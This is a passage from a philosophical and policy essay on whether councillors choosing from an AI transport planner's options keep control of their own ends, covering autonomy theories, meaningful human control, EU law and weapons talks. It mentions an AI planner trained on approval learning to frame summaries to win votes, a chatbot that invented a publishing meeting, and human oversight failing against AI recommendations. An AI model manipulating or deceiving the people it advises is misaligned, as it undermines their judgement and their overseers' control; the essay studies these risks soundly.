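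A check at the time of the vote would miss the extra 6,000. The council wants faster commutes, and the ring road provides them. A council with other wants would have picked something else, so the choice looks highly sensitive to the chooser. Asking the councillors whether they stand by their priorities may not help either, since they would probably say yes. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have adjusted to the available options, and they disagree about how much authority such wants have.

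The council can at least keep a record of what councillors wanted at the start. Before the first menu, they can write down their priorities, as in the earlier test for rubber-stamping, along with their reasons, and look at them again ten years later. If the priorities have changed, the council can ask why. A councillor might point to passenger counts showing that most people without cars now live near a railway station. Others can check those counts. Or she might find that every summary she read began with minutes saved, and that she had gradually stopped asking about anything else.

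## Whether picking from someone else's menu sets one's own ends

Ines, one of the councillors, used to object that the express bus served too few people without cars. After ten years of working with the planner, which favors roads, she puts faster commutes first. The planner now offers four honestly described plans, and she votes for the ring road because it cuts commutes the most. The orbital bus network hasn't been on the list for years. It is unclear whether the end behind her vote is her own or one the planner gave her.

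Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of *autonomy*, or self-government. Few think autonomy requires freedom from all influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that everything people do is a response to circumstances they don't control. The hard part is distinguishing influences that contribute to a person's decisions from those that take over the decisions. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction belong in the second group, but they disagree about why.

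### Enough options and no manipulation

Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy as suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz's example of an inadequate range is a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as whether to sleep now or a little later. Variety therefore matters more than number, so four road plans may offer less choice than one road plan and one railway plan.

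But Raz is judging whole lives. Ines also chooses her job, her party and her friends, so one narrow transport menu doesn't leave her nearly as constrained as the man in the pit. The philosopher Wall argues for a tougher standard, which judges a set of options by whether it is the best for the person, not merely adequate. By that standard, leaving out the orbital network could count against the menu even if the other four plans were adequate.

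Independence rules out manipulation, which Raz describes as leaving a person's options alone but distorting how she decides or forms her goals. We can't tell from the four plans alone whether Ines was manipulated. Perhaps the planner opened every summary with minutes saved because the engineering reports it learned from did the same. Many people would hesitate to call that manipulation. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if developers rewarded the planner for winning approval and it learned that this opening won votes.

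Raz also holds that people create some of their reasons as they create their lives, an idea that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) examines. After working on a road programme for ten years, Ines may have a real reason to finish it that she lacked at the start. The planner's early menus would then have helped give her that reason, even if nobody manipulated her.

### Standing by a want

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin look instead at how a person's wants relate to one another. Ines wants the ring road, and she can also ask whether she wants to be someone who acts on that. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on first-order wants, and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Ines has this capacity, and after thinking it over she stands by her vote.

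Frankfurt thinks a person's past makes no difference to this verdict. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of their mind, he writes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as their responsibility is concerned (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

But the planner may also have shaped the standards by which Ines reflects. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be free of such disobedient wants. If higher-order wants take priority, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing that reluctance. Friedman finds this implausible, and the opposite does seem true.

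Dworkin replies by adding a condition, which he calls procedural independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his early work already held that identifying with one's motives isn't enough if other people produced that identification through certain kinds of decisive influence. The condition excludes hypnosis and subliminal influence, for example, but he admits that he has no general account of which influences to exclude.

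Dworkin accepts that a person could autonomously choose a life of following orders. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who become "happy slaves" to a superintelligent AI, letting it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. The paper treats this as a loss of agency, however pleasant, because these people no longer determine their own goals. Dworkin would first ask what led them to hand over their decisions.

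### How the want came about

John Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends partly on how she came to have it. Mele (1993) sets out Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

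The council's staff could approximate this test by showing Ines ten years of summaries, each opening with minutes saved, and asking whether she would have objected at the time. Her priority fails the test if she says she would have demanded different summaries, but it may pass if she says minutes saved was a sensible place to start.

Her answer might not settle the matter, because people can value a result and dislike the process behind it. A pianist may love playing and hate the way her teacher drilled her. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also discusses the problem that such tests seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The experiment that reordered people's X feeds gives that worry some support, since most participants noticed no effect.

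Mele defends the importance of history with more extreme cases. In one, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, someone implants the values of a ruthless killer in her, and the next morning she acts on them. Even if she fully endorses her new values, we may be inclined to say that she isn't responsible for what she does, whereas Frankfurt would say that she is.

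Ines's case is much milder. Her priorities changed over ten years, through a series of decisions she took part in, and she had presumably always cared a little about commuting times. Mele's formal condition doesn't apply to her, because it covers only sudden, radical changes that replace values which would have ruled the action out. She may still lack responsibility for her vote, since the condition describes only one way of losing it.

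Mele also doesn't require people to have built their own values, only to lack a certain kind of bad history. He allows that a being who came into existence fully formed, if such a being is possible, might be responsible for its first act. On this view, a person who picks from someone else's menu may still be setting her own ends, since everyone's values come from somewhere.

### Wants that shrink to fit

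Suppose Ines now tells a colleague that the orbital buses would run empty anyway, though she has seen no passenger forecast. She lost interest in the buses when they stopped appearing on the menu, and came up with this reason later. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

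Elster asks why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if the arrangements have shaped those wants. The fox, by his own account, loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes. Ines, if surveyed, would likewise say that she doesn't miss the orbital network.

Adjusting to circumstances can also be sensible. If Ines learned that the national government would pay only for roads, she might deliberately make herself care about getting the most from them. Elster calls this *character planning* and approves of it. Colburn argues that Elster never finds a principled line between character planning and the kind of adjustment he criticizes. The line can't be whether the change is conscious, because people become hungry without deciding to, and hunger doesn't threaten autonomy.

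Colburn draws the line at *covert influence*, meaning influence that would stop explaining a person's want if she knew about it. His example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame ice-cream adverts during a film. A viewer who learns of the trick may still want ice cream, but she then has to find another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving.

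Suppose a colleague tells Ines that she dismissed the orbital buses because the planner had stopped offering them. She can't accept that explanation and still believe that she dismissed them for lack of passengers. If the colleague says instead that she cares more about commuting because she learned how long people sit in traffic, she can accept this without changing her mind. She might also accept that she chose a plan because it was openly marked "recommended", since she could say that she followed the advice because the planner knows more than she does. Colburn claims only that the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

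### Power that is used kindly

Suppose a better planner replaces the old one. It offers the orbital network, Ines chooses it on reflection, and she is happy with how she came to want it. Frankfurt, Christman and Elster would have little to object to. But the company that runs the planner could drop any plan from the list whenever it liked, and the council couldn't detect or stop this.

Philip Pettit would say that the council isn't free. He thinks people are unfree when someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. People also remain unfree when the powerful party follows rules that they can't control. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 145* applies this to power exercised through calculation and optimisation, which describes an AI planner quite well. A company might publish its scoring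 formula and still leave the council no way to contest it. But a planner heavily biased towards roads needn't dominate a council that can inspect and change that bias.

Goldwater objects that Pettit's examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. If he is right, a critic of the new planner should look for actual effects, such as councillors softening their complaints for fear of losing the service.

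In some of these disagreements, people are talking about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. Ines could therefore hold an end that is fully her own while a company dominates her council, or absorb one from a planner while sitting on a council that nobody dominates.

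Frankfurt and those who think a want's history matters do disagree about whether a bad origin can disqualify a want that a person now stands by. The historical view looks stronger for this purpose. Under a test that considers only present attitudes, a planner would score highest if it had steered Ines so thoroughly that she had no reservations left.

### Finding out what one wants

These accounts are easiest to apply if Ines already has a definite end when she sees the menu. Drexler's division of labour relies on a similar assumption. An ancient precedent is Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about what leads to ends, not about the ends themselves.

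Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argue that people deliberate about ends as well. Wiggins distinguishes two things that can "lead to" an end, a means of achieving it and something that counts as achieving it. A cloak is a means of keeping warm, and a cold person already knows what warmth is. But someone who wants an interesting holiday first has to work out what would count as one. Ines's old aim of "good access" was like the holiday. It could mean reaching the hospital within 40 minutes, getting home after a night shift, or visiting a friend on a Sunday. She might not know which she cares about until she sees a plan that offers one without the others.

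Richardson calls this *specifying* an end. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends* he argues that it needn't be arbitrary, because a person can look for the version that best fits all her other ends. If Ines also cares about low-paid hospital staff, the night-shift version fits better than the Sunday one.

If that is how people arrive at their ends, whoever writes the options helps form them. If the buses stop at ten in the evening in all four plans, the plans give Ines no reason to think about night shifts. The question put to her matters too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that people can judge the same options differently when they have different questions in mind. Ines might choose one plan if she asks which saves the most time, and another if she asks who still can't get home.

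Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on AI assistance too often takes the person's goal as settled. Ji borrows Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, which means facing a life-changing choice as one's own, and *drifting* into a future through inertia or circumstance. A system can make drifting look like opting, even when it offers plenty of options. In Ji's most extreme example, a chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems for months, then promised him a publishing contract and named a place to sign it. The chatbot had made up the meeting, but he prepared for it carefully.

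This complicates the earlier measures of sensitivity, which compare outcomes under different wants. If Ines has only a vague wish for good access before she sees the menu, there is no definite want to hold fixed. The council could instead give two groups of residents the same vague brief but different menus, then ask each group what it now means by good access. Different answers would show that the menus had influenced the residents' ends, though not that anyone was worse off.

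The influence can be welcome. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored how people might use an AI agent for advance care planning, in which a person decides what medical treatment she would want if she later couldn't speak for herself. Participants could imagine the agent as a proxy that upheld their earlier wishes, or as an "elicitor" that talked with them to clarify their values and left the decisions to them. One participant asked the agent for more alternatives and more detail about complications and side effects.

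Someone who has never thought about a feeding tube probably has no settled view of one, so describing the option helps her form a view. But the description could replace her judgement if the conversation ended there. Much seems to depend on whether her reaction changes what the AI offers next.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* makes the stronger claim that a system can support a person's search for the truth only if it seeks the truth itself, and so must be a kind of agent. If so, the planner Drexler describes may not be the best help in forming ends, because it has none of its own. But a system could probably ask useful questions without caring about the answers, as a good questionnaire does.

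### The parity argument

Defenders of AI planners can reply that people have always chosen from menus that others wrote. Voters pick from the candidates that parties nominate, patients from the treatments their doctors mention, and ministers from the options their officials draft. If choosing from such menus stopped people from setting their own ends, hardly anyone would ever have set their own ends.

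The reply refutes the claim that someone else's menu is a problem in itself, since none of the accounts above requires choosers to write their own options. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because some human menus are bad too. Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, for example, could leave voters no better off than before. And where human menus work well, the reason may be features that AI menus lack.

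An AI planner can be far more skilled than the councillors and still be comparable to a doctor, since a surgeon already knows far more about surgery than her patient. Its skill at predicting their choices is more worrying. A doctor has only a rough idea of what will persuade a patient, but a planner might know very well what will persuade each councillor. That would make it easier to influence them covertly, though developers could choose not to train the planner to do this.

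The number of cities using the same planner matters mainly because it affects how many alternatives people can compare. Officials in different cities draft different options, so Ines might discover orbital buses by visiting a city that runs them. If a thousand cities use the same planner, there may be no such city to visit. She could still stand by her priorities, but she would have fewer chances to find out what had shaped them.

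The gap in accountability between an AI planner and a doctor or political party is smaller than it first appears. Doctors can lose their licences and parties can lose elections, while punishing a planner would be pointless. But a city can sue the company behind the planner. Staff can also rerun the planner with a different brief and see what changes, which they can't do with an official's memory of a meeting. Good law could probably close most of the remaining gap.

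For Pettit, the power to dismiss the adviser would matter most. People have this power over human advisers to varying degrees. A patient can usually change doctors, but in some countries ministers can't dismiss senior officials, and no single voter can get rid of a party, though voters can support a rival or start a new one. A city can cancel a software contract, but this achieves little if it has closed its planning office and every competing product runs on the same model. The parallel with human advisers would then fail because of how the city had arranged things, not because the planner was an AI.

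The patient also differs from Ines because she is choosing for herself, not for other people. Ji complains that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system instead of the people whose lives the decision affects. Residents without cars never saw the menu, and testing whether Ines's ends are her own does little to show whether the plan serves theirs. The same problem arises with human planners, so the parity argument holds here, but that doesn't help those residents.

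### Conditions that would satisfy the rival accounts

Incompatibilists hold that people don't govern themselves if earlier causes beyond their control fully explain what they do, so for them the source of the menu makes no difference. The other accounts disagree about what is necessary for a choice to be one's own, but the same conditions could satisfy all of them.

Suppose Ines reads the old summaries, sees how they favoured minutes saved, and asks the planner for plans built around the hospital's night shift, which she then compares with the ring road. The council can inspect how the planner scores plans, change the scoring, and hand the work to its own staff if it cancels the contract. Ines still prefers the ring road, and her reasons hold up now that she knows all this.

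Frankfurt would have required much less to accept her choice. If nobody had shown her the summaries, Christman and Colburn could still doubt that her priority was her own. If she couldn't have obtained the night-shift plans, Elster could suspect that she had merely stopped wanting what she couldn't have, and Richardson could doubt that she had worked out what she meant by access. If the council couldn't change or replace the planner, Pettit would object no matter how well it had served her.

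## Meaningful human control as a test

Courts and governments have to judge whether a particular arrangement leaves people in charge, even while philosophers debate whether Ines's ends are her own. One standard they can use is *meaningful human control*. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

### Where the phrase came from

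In 2013 the British government promised that its weapons would always operate under human control. Its Ministry of Defence had already written that a drone able to report a target to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one that fires by itself, and that the second kind could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the UK campaign group Article 36, argued that the promise therefore needed a definition. It pointed out that a person sets some limits even for a fully autonomous weapon, so setting limits can't be enough to count as human control.

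The group called for meaningful human control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, the likely effects and why a particular object had been suggested as a target. Someone would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

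Part of the argument was about ends. Under the laws of war, a commander must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Article 36 argued that nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive, so applying the rule takes moral judgement. A council weighing faster commutes against better access faces the same kind of problem, with much less at stake.

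The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people could now mean control over an attack, a weapon or some of a weapon's functions. The wider idea of human control is even vaguer. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he was worried about AI improving itself "without human direction". A council that approves whatever its planner recommends could sincerely support Burnham's principle.

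### Tracking the chooser's reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn meaningful human control into conditions that engineers could design for. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may control one part of a process but not a more important part, or may lack the information or options to make a difference. A council that votes on four plans it had no part in writing could be in this position.

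In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people control an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by extending the process to include machines, and derive two conditions they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

The first is *tracking*. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about the world. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour should have changed to match.

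Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. An AI transport planner could succeed in the same way. Suppose it scores plans by minutes saved, but the council wants better access for people without cars. If those people happen to live along the busiest commuter routes, its plans will serve them well, but the same planner will neglect them in a city where they live elsewhere.

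Tracking resembles sensitivity to the chooser but requires more. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the offer changed with the chooser's ideal, but the proposer used the chooser's wishes only to work out how large a budget the chooser would accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to implement people's reasons effectively, which this proposer doesn't do.

A free vote can fail the test even when the proposer isn't scheming. Suppose Ines cares about hospital staff who finish work at 22:30, but the last bus leaves at 22:15 in all four plans. She can vote for any plan or against all of them, but her concern won't affect the buses. It would have made a difference if the planner had asked what she meant by access, or if she had sent the plans back with that complaint and received a later bus.

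However, the definition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must track, only that they be human and relevant. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. A road-leaning planner might carry out the priorities of the company that built it, and an engineer could then argue that it is under meaningful human control, even though the council's priorities hardly affect the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding whose reasons are relevant is itself a moral judgement. For a planner that serves an elected council, the obvious answer seems to be the council and the residents, but somebody has to write that into the test because "human control" alone doesn't imply it.

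Meeting the standard also does little to show that the ends are good. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war, and it does what she wants. They count this as meaningful human control, and she is to blame for the attack. By the same reasoning, a council that deliberately cuts off a poor neighbourhood is in control of its plan.

### Tracing the outcome to a person

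The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for its use. An organisation can easily fail this test by dividing the two requirements between groups. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will use it responsibly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is in control.

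The late bus could happen this way. The company's engineers know that the planner sets timetables from average passenger numbers and ignores hospital shifts, but they consider timetables the council's business. The councillors know that voters will blame them for a bad timetable, but they assume the planner looked at the shifts. The council could close this gap by giving one transport officer the training to understand the planner, time to examine its plans, and the authority to delay a vote.

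Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a council that closes its planning office may find five years later that it can't judge the plans it receives. It would still bear some responsibility for approving a bad one, because it chose to give up the means of checking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers also have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to find out whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

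Their account also covers people who choose under terrible constraints. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call him the "choice architect". An AI planner that offers four bad plans plays a similar role, but it isn't a person who can answer for them, so responsibility has to be traced further, to whoever configured it, bought it or wrote the brief.

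The phrase "in a position to understand" leaves a loophole. Councillors who receive a 600-page plan are arguably in a position to understand it, even if none of them opens it. A useful test would have to require that they had the time and knowledge to find what mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to favour this reading. They doubt that commanders can assess a complicated weapon just because a procedure requires them to, and they want evidence about what people can actually do.

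### When a recommendation counts as the decision

European data protection law has dealt with a similar problem in lending. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It explained its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

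The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced an automated score, and that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan. The EU's top court rejected this argument, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023).

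The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA hadn't decided anything. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

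The ruling allows credit scores only if they have a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether German law provided one. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how lenders used the scores.

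This approach looks past the formal division of roles to what happens in practice, which is what a council would need. The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals based on their personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a transport plan, but its reasoning fits one part of a planner's work. A plan that the planner leaves off the menu is like an applicant with a low score, since the council will almost certainly not adopt it. The four plans on the menu are like applicants whose scores are good enough for the bank to consider. Even if the council chooses freely among those four, the planner has already rejected all the others.

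A council that applied the "draws strongly" test only to the planner's recommendation would miss this. It might reject the recommended plan three times out of four and conclude that it decides for itself, although every plan it adopted came from the same menu. The test can also wrongly indicate reliance. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may have checked each case and found that the score was right. Swapping the recommendation, as in the earlier test for rubber-stamping, would show whether the decision-maker relies on it or merely agrees with it.

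### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Under Article 14, developers of "high-risk" systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people recommendations. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

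These duties nearly meet the tracing condition, because they require a person who understands the system and has the power to act. They do less to meet the tracking condition, because an overseer who can reverse an output still can't restore an omitted plan she has never heard of. Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it either, since the testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

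Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed fields such as lending and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An AI system that helps a council plan transport probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, which doesn't seem to include advice on where to build a tram. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, although the idea of meaningful human control began with military systems.

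### Reviewing targets in seconds

The most serious allegations about nominal human control concern the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli military system called Lavender for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was confirming that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

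The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and the army's own rules.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the sources are anonymous and the records are secret. Both accounts could also be true, since an army can require an independent examination that some of its officers don't carry out. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final confirmation if someone else had already studied the evidence. But if the officers' account is accurate, the review fails the tracking condition. Checking whether the target is a man can't reveal that he is a civilian with the wrong phone or a similar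 name. The officer would have given the same approval whether the evidence against the man was strong or weak.

Speed makes this kind of review harder elsewhere too. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. This figure shows how many decisions a proposer can generate in a day, but not how long anyone spent on each target, since many analysts can work at once. The software in the Air Force trials was even faster.

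### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN-backed treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions generally require consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations.

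The experts' final report was weaker than many of those states wanted. IANS writes that US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. References to explainability and traceability also disappeared, which would have helped investigators find out how a system reached a targeting decision and who was responsible. The report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

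A conference in November was supposed to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how, over the final night, a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" became an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries hope to finish by 2028 but haven't committed to binding rules. Løvold, who is highly critical of the outcome, thinks it leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over any such rules in this forum.

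The general phrase "human control" commits negotiators to little. In the September text, they kept it but deleted the provisions that would have let anyone check for it. Even the deleted review requirement would have been a modest safeguard, since a 20-second check might have satisfied it.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that, according to the available evidence, people mostly can't provide the oversight they call for. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. They make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

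For example, suppose that 5 in every 100 plans from a city's own staff are harmful after the usual checks, compared with 10 in every 100 from an AI planner before any human review. The city would otherwise reject the planner, but it goes ahead because a rule requires people to review the plans. If the reviewers catch 14 per cent of the harmful plans, 8.6 in every 100 still get through, and the city is worse off than before. The reviewers would have to catch more than half of the harmful plans for the planner to be the safer choice.

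A defender of oversight can point out that 8.6 is still better than 10, so the review helps if the city was going to buy the planner anyway. Green's objection is strongest where the promise of oversight changes the decision to adopt a system, and it isn't obvious how often that happens.

Human review can also bring in facts that the system never had, a benefit that a catch rate doesn't measure. If a nurse explains to a transport officer that her last bus leaves too early, the officer can see what is wrong with the timetable even if the officer knows nothing about the planner's calculations. This only works if the officer can change the timetable. European data protection law provides for similar review by giving people the right to human intervention in some automated decisions and the right to contest them.

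Another reply is that the rules should demand oversight that works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that overseers need enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Under a rule like this, a signature from someone without these wouldn't count as oversight. The rule would also be fairer to the person signing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for systems they can't control may be morally wrong as well as hard to enforce in court.

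Green's own proposal is close to this. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the purchase. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen when that evidence is missing. A typical oversight rule lets the agency appoint a reviewer and start using the system, while Green's proposal would make it wait for the evidence.

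Green's order seems better for a decision like the council's, because a ten-year transport contract leaves time to test the reviewers first. Staff could plant faulty plans and swap recommendations, as described earlier, and publish the results before the council signs. They would need to repeat the tests, since reviewers who do well in the first month may stop looking closely by the second year. The contract would also have to let the city stop using the planner if the reviewers fail.

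## Competing proposers and critics

A council with doubts about its reviewers could also hire a second planner. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the proposer can get a chooser who wants 50 to accept 80, but only because nobody else can propose an option. A rival might therefore help the council more than a careful review would, depending on what the rival wants.

### Two proposers with different aims

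Suppose again that the chooser's ideal budget is 50 and the status quo is 20. One proposer's ideal is 90 and the other's is 10. Each makes an offer, and the chooser takes whichever is closer to 50. If the first offers 80, the second can win with 21, leaving the first far below its ideal. The first would do better to offer 78, but the second could then win with 23. The proposers stop changing their offers only when both offer 50, because neither can then win with a budget it prefers.

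Now suppose the two proposers' ideals are 85 and 90. If one offers 80, the other could win with 79, but it would rather have 80. Neither has a reason to offer less than 80, so the chooser does no better with two proposers than with one.

This changes if proposers also earn a fee when the chooser accepts their offer. If the fee matters more to them than a small change in the budget, one will undercut 80 with 79, the other will reply with 78, and the offers will again fall to 50. Competition for contracts can therefore help even when every planner is biased in the same direction. But the chooser in this model knows exactly what each offer is worth. A council that relies on the planners' own descriptions may pay the fee to whichever planner writes most persuasively.

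### What several biased advisers can guarantee

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about advice. In their model, a user chooses an action without knowing some facts that affect how well it will turn out. Several AI advisers know more than she does, and each tries to steer her toward the action that suits it or its developer. The developers fix how their advisers will converse before the user arrives, much as a company finishes a model before releasing it. The user knows how each adviser behaves and makes the best use of them all.

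The main assumption concerns utility functions, which score how good each action is for someone in each possible state of the world. The user's utility function must lie close to the *convex hull* of the advisers' functions. The hull contains every weighted average of those functions, with weights that add up to one and are never negative. Formally, there must be weights wᵢ and a constant c such that

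|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y, where u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is adviser i's, and ε measures how far the best average misses. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which is best.

In the budget example, suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. If the proposers' ideals are 10 and 90, the average of their losses, (x − 10)² and (x − 90)², is (x − 50)² + 1,600. This is the chooser's own loss plus a constant, so she is exactly in the hull, even though each proposer's ideal is 40 away from hers. If the proposers' ideals are 85 and 90, every weighted average of their losses is lowest between 85 and 90, so no weights give her ideal of 50.

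The first theorem compares these advisers with a perfectly aligned one, which shares the user's goals exactly. It applies if a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the user enough to identify her best action. Any of the advisers could switch to giving the aligned adviser's advice, and the user would act on it whoever gave it. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing how it converses, so each adviser's utility must already be at least as high as it would be under perfect advice. The same holds for every weighted average of the advisers' utilities, and one of those averages is close to the user's own utility. Her utility must therefore be within 2ε of what perfect advice would give her, and she doesn't have to work out the weights. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, she loses at most 0.06.

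A second theorem covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly worse action. Her information must overlap with the advisers', so that either is less useful to someone who already has the other. An aligned adviser then only has to convey the approximate value of each action. But the guarantee is much weaker in practice. With four options, the paper's formula guarantees a loss below 0.3 only after roughly 10²⁴ rounds of conversation, even if ε is zero. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

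In the third theorem, the user tests all the advisers and then deals only with the best one, as a council might award a single contract after a trial. This theorem requires no assumption about information. If the winner's advice fell well short of perfect, any rival could replace it by offering perfect advice. If no rival wants to, they must all prefer the current outcome, and the user must prefer it too, on average. But she has to judge correctly how well she would do with each adviser, and a council may not know whether a tram was a good idea until ten years later.

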